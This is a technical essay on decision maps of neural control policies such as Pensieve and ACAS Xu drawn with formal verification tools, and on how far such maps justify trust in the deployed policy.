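# Decision maps of neural policies drawn from formal verification, and how far they justify trust

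## What a decision map is, and the argument for trusting one

A decision map is a plot of what a trained neural network would do across many situations. The network, called a policy, takes in numbers describing the current situation and picks one action from a short list. Each axis represents one of those numbers, and the colour at each point shows which action the policy ranks highest there. Engineers want such plots because a trained policy has no readable rules, only thousands of numerical weights that nobody can follow by eye. Formal verification is a family of methods for proving statements about every point in a region at once. It lets engineers colour whole areas of the map, whereas ordinary testing covers only the points somebody tried.

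An input here is a single number that the policy receives, and a full set of inputs describes a state. A map plots two inputs, but most policies have more, so whoever draws the map has to fix each of the others at some value. These are called the held inputs. A slice is the set of states produced by varying only the two plotted inputs.

### One decision by Pensieve

In *Neural Adaptive Video Streaming with Pensieve*, Mao, Netravali and Alizadeh (2017) trained a neural network to choose the quality of streamed video. A streaming server stores a video in short chunks, about four seconds each in their tests, with every chunk available at six bit rates: 300, 750, 1200, 1850, 2850 and 4300 kilobits per second (kbps). Higher rates look better but take longer to download. Pensieve picks one of the six rates before each chunk is downloaded.

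The policy has 25 inputs. Eight are the connection speeds measured over the last eight chunks, eight are the times those chunks took to arrive, and six are the sizes of the next chunk at each available bit rate. The other three are the seconds of video in the player's buffer, the number of chunks left, and the last bit rate chosen.

Suppose the buffer holds 10 seconds of video, the connection runs at 2000 kbps and the last chunk was encoded at 750 kbps. A four-second chunk at 4300 kbps contains 17,200 kilobits, so it takes 8.6 seconds to arrive and leaves 5.4 seconds in the buffer, including the new chunk. A second chunk at that rate would freeze the picture for about three seconds. A chunk at 1850 kbps would instead arrive in 3.7 seconds and leave the buffer slightly fuller than before. Pensieve's network turns the 25 inputs into six probabilities, one for each bit rate, and the rate with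 the largest probability is the top-ranked action.

Mao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to produce the rule behind those probabilities, rather than writing it by hand. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its weights to favour the actions that earned more. They trained theirs in a simulator that runs through 100 hours of video downloads in 10 minutes. In the simplest version of the reward, each chunk earns its bit rate in megabits per second, minus 4.3 for every second of frozen picture, minus the size of any change in bit rate from the previous chunk. Raising the bit rate therefore adds nothing to that chunk's reward, because the gain and the penalty for changing cancel. It increases the total reward only if the player can hold the higher rate afterwards, so a single choice of bit rate is hard to judge without some idea of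 what comes next.

Mao and colleagues report that the trained policy outperformed the best existing scheme by an average of 12% to 25%, on a score built from the same three components as the reward. But a good average doesn't establish how the network behaves in any particular region of its input space.

### ACAS Xu

The other system that recurs in this literature is ACAS Xu, the version of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X for unmanned aircraft, where mistakes have worse consequences. It tracks one nearby aircraft, the intruder, and issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3.0.

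The original design of the aircraft collision avoidance system looked up its advice in a table of scores. According to *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018), the table is too large for current avionics, so its developers trained neural networks to approximate it. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that the table takes up over 2 gigabytes and that the networks that could replace it take up under 3 megabytes.

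Seven quantities describe an encounter: the distance to the intruder, the angle to it, its heading, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The last two determine which network is used. There are five possible previous advisories, and *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) lists nine settings of the time to lost separation, so there are 45 networks. Each takes the other five quantities as inputs and scores every advisory. "Top-ranked" means the lowest score for ACAS Xu and the highest for Pensieve.

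### What a verifier does

Both systems use rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU computes a weighted sum of the values from the previous layer and outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A unit is active when its sum is positive. When the set of active units is fixed, the network only multiplies by constants and adds, so it is a single linear function. A set of inputs that share the same pattern of active units is therefore called a linear region.

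For example, a toy network has one input x and two hidden units, max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and its output y is their sum. It has two linear regions, with y = x when x is positive and y = −x when x is negative.

A property is a statement that every input in a given set leads to an output in a given set. For the toy network, one property is that whenever x lies between −1 and 1, y is at most 1.5. For ACAS Xu, one of the properties Katz and colleagues checked is that an intruder directly ahead never produces a clear-of-conflict advisory.

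To prove a property, a verifier searches for a counterexample. It gives a solver three constraints: the state lies in the given set, the outputs are what the network computes from that state, and those outputs violate the property. If some state meets all three, it is a counterexample, and an engineer can run the network on it to reproduce the failure. If no state does, the property holds everywhere in the set, including at points nobody thought to test. Unlike a long run of failed attacks, this search is exhaustive, because the solver splits the possibilities into cases according to which units are active and finds a contradiction in each. The toy network has only two cases. A violation needs y above 1.5, but y = x cannot exceed 1 in one region, and y = −x cannot exceed 1 in the other.

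Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, which allows up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns. Katz and colleagues avoided most of them by tightening the bounds on each unit as the search went on, and they often found that after splitting on about 10% of the units the rest had only one possible setting. They proved the clear-of-conflict property for all 42 networks on which they tested it. The problem is still NP-complete, so in the worst case the work grows explosively with the size of the network, and some searches run out of time. A timeout is neither a proof nor a counterexample. (Readers who go to the literature should check the labels. In *Reluplex* the result UNSAT means the property holds, while Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies*, use SAT for that.)

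A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or produces a counterexample. Many of the faster tools are incomplete. They compute an over-approximation, which is a set that contains every output the network can produce and possibly others. If every output in that set satisfies the property, so does every output the network can produce.

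Even in the toy network, bounds can be too loose to prove a true property. If we treat its two units separately, each can take any value from 0 to 1, so the calculation bounds their sum between 0 and 2, although the true range is 0 to 1. This calculation cannot prove the true property "y is at most 1.5", so a sound but incomplete verifier has to return "unknown". Splitting the input range at zero and repeating the calculation on each half lowers the upper bound to 1 in both, which proves the property. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) describes this kind of repeated splitting as the common remedy for loose bounds, and warns that the number of pieces grows exponentially in the worst case.

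### Other pictures of a policy

A coloured area on a map drawn from verification means that, with the held inputs at their stated values, every combination of the two plotted inputs inside the area gives the same top-ranked action. *Analyzing Learning-Based Networked Systems with Formal Verification* (Dethise, Canini and Narodytska, 2021) presents such maps for Pensieve, with buffer and throughput on the axes. A method based on over-approximation may leave some cells undecided because it could not establish a single action for them.

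A plot of sampled points can look identical to a verified decision map. It is made by running the network at many points and colouring each by the action chosen, so it establishes the action only at those points. Katz and colleagues include one in *Reluplex*, a view from above of a head-on encounter in which each pixel shows the best advisory for an intruder at that spot. They turned to proof because the plot came from a finite set of samples, and other inputs might still produce a wrong advisory.

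Sampling works better when states are discrete, because there are no states between neighboring samples to miss. *Glyph-Based Visual Analysis of Q-Learning Based Action Policy Ensembles on Racetrack* (Groß, Klauck and colleagues, 2022) uses a driving benchmark in which a car moves over a grid of cells at whole-number velocities and must reach a goal without hitting a wall. The tool runs the network on every state the user selects and draws a small symbol for the chosen acceleration. This isn't a proof in the verifier's sense, but on a finite grid the tool can test every state, and it does so quickly. Running ten policies on the largest of three tracks, with 121 velocities in each of 606 free cells, took 3.2 seconds.

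Unlike a decision map, a saliency map highlights the inputs that most influenced a single decision, such as the part of the screen that led a game-playing agent to act. In the terms reviewed in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), this is a local explanation because it concerns one choice of action, not the whole policy. A saliency map for Pensieve might show that buffer length strongly influenced its latest choice, but it would not show which bit rate Pensieve would pick with two seconds less in the buffer.

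The last of these pictures shows a simpler model, often a decision tree, that an engineer has trained to imitate the network. Saulières counts 34 works that explain a policy through such a surrogate, 17 of them with trees. Even a perfectly accurate drawing of the surrogate is only informative about the network to the extent that the two agree. Dethise and colleagues expect some disagreement, because the surrogate has fewer parameters and generally cannot match the network's complexity. In a state where they disagree, the tree might select 750 kbps while the deployed network selects 1850 kbps.

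The verified map is the only one of these pictures that covers a continuous region of the actual network's behaviour without gaps. This advantage is an understandable reason to want to rely on the map.

### The inspection argument

Dethise and colleagues write that verification can help draw an accurate picture of an agent's behaviour, so that people can "perform visual inspection and improve its trustworthiness". For Pensieve, they say, operators can look at the map to check that decisions are "in line with the expected behavior". Groß and colleagues go further and want visualisation at the core of the tools engineers use to certify a policy. They argue that if intensive analysis finds no weaknesses, particularly in regions known to be critical, "confidence has been built for certification".

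Neither paper spells out the steps from picture to trust. The argument below is a reconstruction of what those steps would have to be.

1. The map matches the policy that runs.
2. The map covers the states that matter.
3. Acceptable single decisions add up to acceptable conduct over time.
4. A competent reader would notice a fault that the map shows.

Therefore, a map that looks right justifies trust in the policy.

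This argument goes further than either group does. Dethise and colleagues speak of improving trustworthiness, and Groß and colleagues expect visual analysis to work alongside formal verification. But an operator who approves a policy after seeing nothing odd in its map has relied on all four premises, whether or not anyone listed them. The proof behind a verified map shows only that the colours are right for the encoded network on the slice drawn. If the word "verified" makes the operator feel sure of the rest of the argument too, the result is false confidence, which means trusting the policy more than the map justifies.

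Even with a proof, a decision map may not match the running policy. The solver works on constraints built from the network's stored weights, and the deployed system may process the network's output further. Pensieve makes its final choice by a random draw weighted by the six probabilities, as Dethise and colleagues note, so it sometimes picks a rate other than the one on the map. Mazouni and colleagues define an agent as always taking the most probable action, and for such an agent the map would show the actual choice.

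An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, and a map plots two of them while holding the other three fixed. With just ten values for each held input, there are 1,000 maps for one network and 45,000 for the whole family of 45. Nobody will look at that many, so an inspector sees a few and has to assume that the others resemble them.

A policy also acts repeatedly in closed loop, where each action changes the state from which it next chooses. Marzari and colleagues warn that a policy can be robust at every step and still end in a safety violation, because small errors compound over a long run. Most of the tools they catalogue check one decision at a time. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* reaches the verdict in its title by following the aircraft and the networks together, so for ACAS Xu the worry is more than theoretical.

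The premise that a reader will notice faults in the map is the least defended, although Groß and colleagues did try their tool with 20 users. To notice a fault, a person needs some expectation of what the map should show. For ACAS Xu, an inspector can look up the correct advisory in the original score table. Pensieve has no such table, so its inspector has only a rough idea of good behaviour, such as choosing a low bit rate when the connection is slow and the buffer is short. A fault that fits this idea will look like good behaviour.

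## Exact decision maps on a two-dimensional slice

### A policy small enough to draw by hand

A toy version of Pensieve shows where the shapes in a decision map come from. It has two inputs, the buffer b and the throughput t (the measured speed of the connection), each running from 0 to 1, and it chooses between "high" and "low" quality. Its two hidden units are:

- h₁ = max(0, b + t − 1)
- h₂ = max(0, t − b)

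The score of "high" is h₁ + h₂, the score of "low" is always 0.25, and the policy picks the action with the larger score. The policy has only two inputs, so the map shows all of it without holding any input fixed.

The unit h₁ is active above the line b + t = 1, and h₂ is active above the line t = b. These lines are the diagonals of the square, so they cut it into four triangles. Each triangle is a linear region with its own formula for the score of "high", and the decision boundary lies where that formula equals 0.25.

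| Triangle | Active units | Score of "high" | "High" wins where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | none | 0 | nowhere |
| Left | h₂ | t − b | t > b + 0.25 |
| Top | h₁ and h₂ | 2t − 1 | t > 0.625 |
| Right | h₁ | b + t − 1 | b + t > 1.25 |

In the top triangle, b cancels out because (b + t − 1) + (t − b) = 2t − 1. The full boundary rises from the left edge at t = 0.25 to (0.375, 0.625), runs level to (0.625, 0.625), and falls to the right edge at t = 0.25. It bends only where it passes from one triangle into the next. "High" covers 9/64 of the square in the left triangle, 15/64 in the top one and 9/64 in the right one, for a total of 33/64, or just over half.

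The right-hand side of this map is sensible. A fuller buffer protects the viewer from a freeze, so the policy tolerates a slower connection before it drops to low quality. On the left, a fuller buffer makes the policy more cautious. With throughput at 0.6, it chooses "high" when the buffer is at 0.2, "low" at 0.5 and "high" again at 0.8. It therefore picks the larger download at 0.2, where the viewer is closest to a freeze, but not at 0.5.

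An inspector could easily miss this fault, because the map is "low" along the bottom, where the connection is slow, and "high" along the top, where it is fast. To see it, the inspector has to read the map from left to right and consider how a fuller buffer should change the decision.

### Listing the activation patterns with a solver

A real network has too many parameters for anyone to read the dividing lines off its formulas. Pensieve's has around 110,000 trainable ones. To draw its map, Dethise and colleagues rewrote the network as a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. They solved it with CPLEX, a general-purpose solver for such programs.

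The encoding gives each ReLU a switch z, which is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it is not, and two variables y and s that cannot be negative:

- weighted sum = y − s
- if z = 1, then s = 0
- if z = 0, then y = 0

Here y is the unit's output, and s is the size of the negative part of the sum. In the toy policy at b = 0.2 and t = 0.6, the sum for h₁ is −0.2, so z = 0, y = 0 and s = 0.2. The sum for h₂ is 0.4, so z = 1, y = 0.4 and s = 0. The switches z of all the units make up the activation pattern.

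Pensieve's last step turns six scores into six probabilities with a formula that linear pieces can't reproduce exactly. But the formula never changes the order of the scores, so Dethise and colleagues leave it out and build the map by comparing the scores directly.

1. Fix every input except the two on the axes, and limit those two to the range of the plot.
2. Choose an action and require its score to be at least as large as every other score.
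3. Ask the solver for any state that meets these constraints, and read off its switches.
4. Replace the network with the linear function that belongs to this pattern. The conditions that keep the pattern in force and the action on top are now linear inequalities in the two plotted inputs, so they enclose a polygon. Colour it.
5. Search for a state with a new pattern. When there is none, move on to the next action.

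For "high" in the toy policy, the search finds three patterns and draws a polygon for each. The solver rejects the fourth pattern, with both units inactive, because it would require 0 to be at least 0.25. The policy can choose "low" under all four patterns, making seven polygons in total. Once the solver finds that no patterns remain for an action, that action's polygons contain every state of its colour on the map.

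Only the constraints on inputs and outputs change between questions, so Dethise and colleagues could also use the same network encoding for questions that need no picture, such as whether 1200 kbps is ever the top-ranked rate.

### The Pensieve maps

Dethise and colleagues drew two maps of Pensieve with buffer and throughput on the axes, using red for 300 kbps and green for 750 kbps. The previous chunk was at 300 kbps in one map and 750 kbps in the other. They set the remaining inputs to their average values in the dataset for the corresponding decision.

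The boundary between red and green lies in a different place in each panel, so the panels are most informative side by side. For any given buffer and throughput there are four possible combinations:

| Choice after 300 kbps | Choice after 750 kbps | Behaviour under steady conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 300 | settles at 300 |
| 750 | 750 | settles at 750 |
| 300 | 750 | keeps the previous rate |
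| 750 | 300 | switches after every chunk |

Between the red and green areas, Dethise and colleagues found a band in which Pensieve keeps its previous rate, whether that was 300 or 750 kbps. They regard this as expected, because it prevents rapid changes of quality when conditions hover near the boundary. It also fits the reward's penalty for changing the bit rate. They describe no region in which Pensieve would switch from 300 to 750 kbps and also from 750 to 300 kbps under the same conditions. Such a region would be an obvious fault, since the picture would alternate between two qualities on a steady connection.

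Outside the band, Pensieve makes the same choice in both panels. If the buffer holds 6 seconds of video and throughput is below 1250 kbps, it always selects 300 kbps. Dethise and colleagues call this safe behaviour, because small chunks let the buffer fill and so prevent a freeze later.

That reading is plausible, but some arithmetic gives reason to doubt it. At just under 1250 kbps, a four-second chunk encoded at 300 kbps arrives in about one second, and the buffer grows from 6 seconds to about 9. A chunk at 750 kbps would arrive in 2.4 seconds, and the buffer would still grow, to 7.6 seconds. The larger chunk would freeze the picture only if the connection fell below 500 kbps. Every further chunk at 300 rather than 750 kbps also earns 0.45 less reward. We can't tell from the map alone whether Pensieve is guarding against a sudden drop, which would be reasonable on a mobile network, or giving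 viewers a needlessly poor picture.

"Always" is also limited to two of the six possible previous rates and one setting of the held inputs. Such restrictions are common in this field. Zangooei, Weil and colleagues observe in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* that existing verification work mostly concerns properties defined around fixed inputs. If the averages differ between the two panels, the previous rate isn't the only reason the boundary moved.

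### Splitting the slice layer by layer

An exact map can also be computed without a solver. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) introduces ExactLine, a method that takes a straight line through the input space and calculates every point on it where a unit switches on or off.

Along a straight line segment, each weighted sum in the network's first layer changes at a constant rate, so it can cross zero at most once. If the sum is q at the start of the segment and r at the end, it crosses zero at the fraction −q/(r − q) of the way along. If that fraction is not between 0 and 1, the unit does not switch anywhere on the segment.

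On the line t = 0.6 in the toy policy, from b = 0 to b = 1, the sum for h₁ rises from −0.4 to 0.6 and crosses zero at b = 0.4. The sum for h₂ falls from 0.6 to −0.4 and crosses zero at b = 0.6. These crossings divide the line into three pieces, and running the policy at their four endpoints gives scores for "high" of 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. The score changes at a constant rate within each piece, so those four numbers determine it everywhere on the line. It falls through 0.25 at b = 0.35 and rises through 0.25 at b = 0.65, and the policy chooses "low" only between those two points.

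For a deeper network, ExactLine repeats the calculation inside each piece. Within a piece, the outputs of one layer change at a constant rate, so the sums in the next layer do too. Suppose we add a second-layer unit, max(0, h₁ + h₂ − 0.25), to the toy policy. On the piece from b = 0 to b = 0.4, its sum goes from 0.35 to −0.05. It reaches zero 0.35/0.40 = 0.875 of the way along, at b = 0.35, which is the decision boundary we found before.

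*SyReNN* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) extends the idea from lines to polygons. The tool computes a network's linear regions on a slice by processing one layer at a time.

1. Start with the slice as a polygon, stored as a list of its corners in counter-clockwise order.
2. Run the network up to the next ReLU layer at each corner. Look for a unit whose weighted sum is positive at one corner and negative at another.
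3. If there is one, find the two places on the polygon's outline where the sum is zero. Cut the polygon in two along the line between them, and put both halves back in the queue.
4. If there is none, no unit in this layer switches anywhere in the polygon. Set the polygon aside.
5. When the queue is empty, carry all the pieces forward to the next layer.

In the toy policy, the starting polygon is the unit square. The sum for h₁ at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) is −1, 0, 1 and 0, so SyReNN cuts along the diagonal from (1, 0) to (0, 1). In each half, the sum for h₂ is positive at one corner and negative at another, so SyReNN cuts both halves along the other diagonal, which crosses the first at (0.5, 0.5). This gives the same four triangles as before. They have five distinct corners in total, and the scores at those corners determine the policy's behaviour over the entire square.

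Checking only the corners is enough because each polygon is convex and the sums are linear within it. If a linear function is positive at every corner of a convex polygon, it is positive throughout. For the same reason, if one action has the top score at every corner, the whole polygon takes that action's colour.

When different actions win at different corners of a polygon, a decision boundary runs through it. In *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) cut each polygon along the straight lines where two scores are equal and keep the part where a given action wins. All the parts for one action form its preimage on the slice, which is the complete set of plotted states that lead to it. Plotting each action's preimage in its own colour produces the decision map. For ACAS Xu, where the lowest score wins, Sotoudeh and Thakur first flip the signs in the final layer.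 ACAS Xu networks receive the intruder's position as a distance and an angle, so straight edges in those two inputs become curves when the map is drawn as a view from above.

### Why two dimensions are affordable

Very few of an ACAS Xu network's 2³⁰⁰ possible activation patterns occur on any one slice. For a single layer of 50 units, the maximum number of pieces grows quickly with dimension. On a line, each unit can switch at most once, so the layer makes at most 51 pieces. On a plane, each unit contributes one straight dividing line, and 50 lines can cut a plane into at most 1 + 50 + 1225 = 1276 pieces, where 1225 is the number of pairs of lines that can cross. In the network's full five-dimensional input space, the same 50 units could make as many as 2,369,936 pieces.

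Some exact methods don't benefit from a small input region. Sotoudeh and Thakur compare ExactLine with an earlier algorithm that always considers every possible combination of signs at each layer, which for a layer of 50 units means 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, combinations. ExactLine and SyReNN consider only the units that change sign on the given line or polygon.

Additional layers multiply the pieces, because each layer can cut every piece the previous one produced. For a line, Sotoudeh and Thakur prove a bound on the order of dˡ segments, where d is the number of units in a layer and l the number of ReLU layers. With a fixed number of layers, this bound grows only polynomially with the network's width. For 300 units in six layers of 50, dˡ is about 1.6 × 10¹⁰.

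Sotoudeh and Thakur describe the worst case for a plane as exponential, reasoning that every unit might split every polygon. That is too pessimistic for a single layer, which can split a polygon into at most 1276 pieces. Over six layers, though, that limit compounds to more than 4 × 10¹⁸ pieces, which is also too many to compute in practice.

Real networks fall far below these limits. On eight slices of an ACAS Xu network, SyReNN found between 30,769 and 38,965 linear regions. The counts are low mainly because most units are stable, meaning they stay active or stay inactive across the whole input region and so don't divide it. Because of this, Sotoudeh and Thakur could often run ExactLine in seconds on networks with over 60,000 units. They cite work by Hanin and Rolnick, who showed that the expected number of regions grows only polynomially with the number of units when the weights are random.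 A trained network's weights are not random, so the evidence for ACAS Xu is the measured counts, and another network could have more regions.

Going from two dimensions to three is harder than going from one to two. A polygon's edges are the neighbouring pairs in its list of corners, so SyReNN doesn't need to store them separately. A solid also has faces, and a list of its corners doesn't specify which corners belong to which face. Sotoudeh and Thakur tried versions for higher dimensions and found that keeping track of all the faces took too much work. So even if an engineer could look at a five-dimensional map, this method would need too much computation to produce one.

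### Exact maps against over-approximation

To find out how much more computation exactness requires, Sotoudeh and Thakur compared SyReNN with DeepPoly, a sound but incomplete method. DeepPoly computes linear lower and upper bounds on each score over a given area of the map. If those bounds leave only one possible decision, the area gets that decision's colour. Otherwise it stays white.

DeepPoly could not determine the advisory at any point when applied to the whole slice at once. The slice was therefore divided into a grid of cells, and DeepPoly was run on each cell separately, at three grid sizes. In each slice in the table, the intruder's position varies while its heading and the speeds of both aircraft stay fixed. Times are in seconds.

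| Slice | Linear regions | SyReNN | DeepPoly, 25 × 25 | DeepPoly, 55 × 55 | DeepPoly, 100 × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head-on, slow | 33,200 | 10.9 | 9.1 | 43.2 | 141.3 |
| Head-on, fast | 30,769 | 10.2 | 8.2 | 39.0 | 128.0 |
| Perpendicular, slow | 37,251 | 12.5 | 9.2 | 42.9 | 141.7 |
| Perpendicular, fast | 33,931 | 11.4 | 8.2 | 39.2 | 127.5 |
| Opposite, slow | 36,743 | 12.1 | 9.8 | 46.7 | 152.5 |
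| Opposite, fast | 38,965 | 13.0 | 9.5 | 45.2 | 147.3 |
| Reverse perpendicular, slow | 36,037 | 11.9 | 9.5 | 45.0 | 146.4 |
| Reverse perpendicular, fast | 33,208 | 10.9 | 8.3 | 39.5 | 130.2 |

Computing the exact map took 10 to 13 seconds per slice. DeepPoly took more than three times as long with 55 × 55 cells, and 11 to 13 times as long with 100 × 100. It was faster than the exact method only on the 25 × 25 grid, where most of the interesting part of the map stayed white. The map became usable with 100 × 100 cells, but its boundaries were still imprecise. These times exclude plotting.

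DeepPoly took about 14 milliseconds per cell on every grid, so its running time depends almost entirely on the number of cells. In the 10.9 seconds that SyReNN took on the first slice, DeepPoly could have processed roughly 760 cells, or a grid of about 27 by 27.

The comparison favours SyReNN, as its developers acknowledge. DeepPoly is designed to answer yes-or-no questions about small regions in which many inputs vary at once, and Sotoudeh and Thakur say they used it beyond that purpose. SyReNN cannot handle such regions. But for colouring a two-dimensional slice of a network this size, there is little reason to accept an approximate map when the exact one is both better and quicker.

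### What sampling missed on ACAS Xu

DeepPoly's white cells at least show where the advisory is unknown. A sampled plot has no white areas, because the plotting software fills the gaps between samples with the samples' colours.

Sotoudeh and Thakur found a case where sampling missed a change in the network's advice. They took a head-on encounter between two aircraft and varied only the distance to the intruder. In the sampled plot, one part of the line was "weak left" throughout. Using ExactLine, they found a strip of "strong left" inside that part, between two samples.

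Samples a distance s apart are certain to hit such a strip only if its width w is at least s. If the strip is narrower and is equally likely to lie anywhere, they miss it with probability 1 − w/s. With one sample every 100 metres, they miss a 30-metre strip 70% of the time.

A two-dimensional grid can be worse than its number of samples suggests, because a strip that runs parallel to the grid can avoid a whole row at once. We can build an example by adding three units to the toy policy, so that the score of "high" increases by:

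200 × [max(0, t − 0.302) − 2 max(0, t − 0.305) + max(0, t − 0.308)]

This expression is zero when t is below 0.302 or above 0.308 and peaks at 0.6 when t = 0.305. Across the bottom triangle, where the score of "high" used to be 0, the policy now chooses "high" when t is between 0.30325 and 0.30675. The new strip is 0.0035 wide and runs through an area that should be entirely "low".

A grid of 101 by 101 points, spaced 0.01 apart, misses the strip. The nearest rows are at t = 0.30 and t = 0.31, where the added expression is exactly zero, so all 10,201 samples return the same scores as they did for the original policy, and the two plots are identical. To be certain of hitting the strip, the inspector would need 287 points on each side, or 82,369 samples, and would have to know the strip's width to choose that number. As Sotoudeh and Thakur point out, in practice it isn't clear what density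 to use. ExactLine doesn't require choosing one. On any line from the bottom of the map to the top, the three added units produce crossings at t = 0.302, 0.305 and 0.308, and the strip appears between them.

To see more of the ACAS Xu network's behaviour, Sotoudeh and Thakur ran ExactLine along many lines, some varying the intruder's distance and others its angle, and overlaid the results on one plot. The network usually advised turning away from a nearby intruder, in a roughly symmetrical pattern on the left and right. But in a sizeable region behind the aircraft, an intruder on the left could prompt a weak left turn, towards the intruder. Sampling at the density they used for comparison missed most of this behaviour.

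SyReNN's polygons fill the gaps that a grid of exact lines leaves. On the full slice, Sotoudeh and Thakur identified three kinds of suspicious behaviour: the band of "weak left" behind the aircraft, pockets of strong turns inside areas of weak ones, and an asymmetrical boundary between "strong left" and "strong right".

It is less clear how much these anomalies matter. A strong left turn where a weak one would do still takes the aircraft in the same direction, but a turn towards an intruder looks worse. Sotoudeh and Thakur judged all of the anomalies from the picture, using symmetry and common sense about which way to turn. They did not check them against the original score table, which would have shown whether each anomaly was already in the table or was introduced by the network.

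They tried to repair the network. For each fault, they specified where on the slice the advisory should change and where it should stay the same, and translated this into constraints at the corners of the linear regions. Then they adjusted individual weights, one at a time, to satisfy as many constraints as possible. The repair raised the share of constraints met from 99.6% to 99.994% for the pockets, from 99.6% to 99.98% for the band, and from 88.5% to 97.0% for the symmetry. These figures don't translate into shares of the map's area, because the constraints cluster where the linear regions are small. Changing five weights was enough to make the band disappear from the map.

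They also drew a second slice, with both aircraft flying 50 kilometres per hour faster. It had the same kinds of fault, and the repairs mostly carried over, although less completely. The share of symmetry constraints met on this slice rose from 88.9% to 95.6%, but the symmetry repair also created a small region of "strong right" inside an area that had been "weak left".

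## Whether the map matches the policy that runs

SyReNN's maps of ACAS Xu are exact for a given set of weights and a given formula for each unit. An aircraft or a video player runs a program that also prepares the inputs, rounds every number and applies some rule to choose an action. If the verifier's assumptions about any of these steps are wrong, the map can be wrong even if the proof is correct. Plotting software can also introduce errors when it turns polygons into pixels.

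### Units the solver cannot represent

Pensieve and ACAS Xu use ReLUs, which a mixed-integer linear program can reproduce exactly. Dethise and colleagues had more trouble with RL-Cache, a policy for content delivery networks, which keep copies of popular files on servers close to users. RL-Cache decides whether a server should store a given file. Its units are exponential linear units, or ELUs:

- ELU(x) = x, if x is positive
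- ELU(x) = α(eˣ − 1), if x is zero or negative

With α = 1, the ELU's output for negative inputs curves smoothly down from 0 and levels off at −1. Linear constraints can't reproduce this curve, so Dethise and colleagues replaced each ELU with a shifted ReLU, usually defined as max(−1, x), which runs straight down to −1 and then stays flat.

The two functions differ most at x = −1, where the ELU gives −0.63 and the shifted ReLU gives −1, a gap of 0.37. The effect on a decision depends on the weights. Suppose a one-unit policy stores a file whenever the unit's output is above −0.8. The weighted sum of the unit's inputs must then be above −1.61 with the ELU, but above −0.8 with the shifted ReLU. For sums between these thresholds, the map would show "reject" where the running policy stores the file.

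Dethise and colleagues acknowledge that this substitution weakens their guarantees. They observed that the difference is generally negligible in the trained network and does not change the output, but they give no error figure. Their finding therefore covers only the cases they looked at, and verification was meant to improve on that kind of evidence.

Their more accurate alternative is to follow the curve with several short straight segments. For example, segments that meet the curve at 0, −1, −2 and −3, with a flat line below −3, reduce the largest error from 0.37 to 0.08. This is slower because each unit now has five linear pieces instead of two, so n units have up to 5ⁿ combinations instead of 2ⁿ.

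Adding segments reduces the error but doesn't eliminate it. A sound encoding is possible, though, because the ELU is never below the shifted ReLU and never more than 0.37 above it. If the solver allowed each unit to take any value in that range, anything it proved would hold for the real network, but some of the map would probably be undecided.

RL-Cache also transforms its inputs, such as file size and request frequency, into numbers that mean little to a person before passing them to the network. Engineers think in terms of the original inputs, so Dethise and colleagues translate each property into the transformed ones. If the transformation were a base-10 logarithm of the size in kilobytes, a range of 10 to 1000 kilobytes would become a range of 1 to 3. Their method requires that a convex region of the original inputs becomes a finite number of convex regions, which they verify separately.

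A map needs the same care, because its edges are straight only in the transformed inputs. For example, an edge that is straight on a logarithmic scale and rises from 0 at 10 kilobytes to 1 at 1000 kilobytes passes through 0.5 at 100 kilobytes. If the plotting software converts the two corners back to kilobytes and joins them with a straight line, the edge passes through 0.09 at 100 kilobytes, so the boundary is in the wrong place even though the solver's result is correct.

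### Rounding

Dethise and colleagues ran their solver, CPLEX, with a precision of 10⁻⁸. They call errors of this size negligible and treat the solver as "essentially sound and complete".

For most maps that is reasonable. An error in the difference between two scores moves the decision boundary by the size of the error divided by the slope of that difference. In the left triangle of the toy policy the slope is 1, so an error of 10⁻⁸ moves the boundary by 10⁻⁸ of the map's height. On a map 1000 pixels high, this is a hundred-thousandth of a pixel. But if two actions were almost tied, and the difference between their scores changed by only 10⁻⁷ from one side of the map to the other, the same error would move the boundary by a tenth of the map.

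The deployed network adds its own rounding errors. It usually computes in floating point, which keeps about 7 significant digits in the 32-bit format and 16 in the 64-bit format. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give the example of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴. A computer working from left to right gets 1 in the 64-bit format but 0 in the 32-bit format, which cannot store 2²⁴ + 1 exactly. Subtracting before adding 1 gives the right answer in both. Parallel hardware may add numbers in a different order on each run, so a network's scores can vary slightly for the same input.

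Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that such small differences can contradict a proof. They trained image classifiers and used a complete verifier, MIPVerify, to certify that no small change to an image would alter its class. They then looked for images that MIPVerify would only just certify, and for small changes to them that still altered the running network's answer. They succeeded in 82 of 320 cases, across two sets of images and five standard ways of computing the same network. The implementation with the largest rounding errors failed in 32 of its 64 cases, and the most resistant one failed in 8 of 64.

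These rates don't apply to ordinary inputs, because Jia and Rinard chose images close to a decision boundary. They also ran CROWN, an incomplete verifier, on the handwritten digits from this set. It certified 29 of the 32 original digits but none of the borderline versions, because its bounds were too loose to prove anything so close to the boundary.

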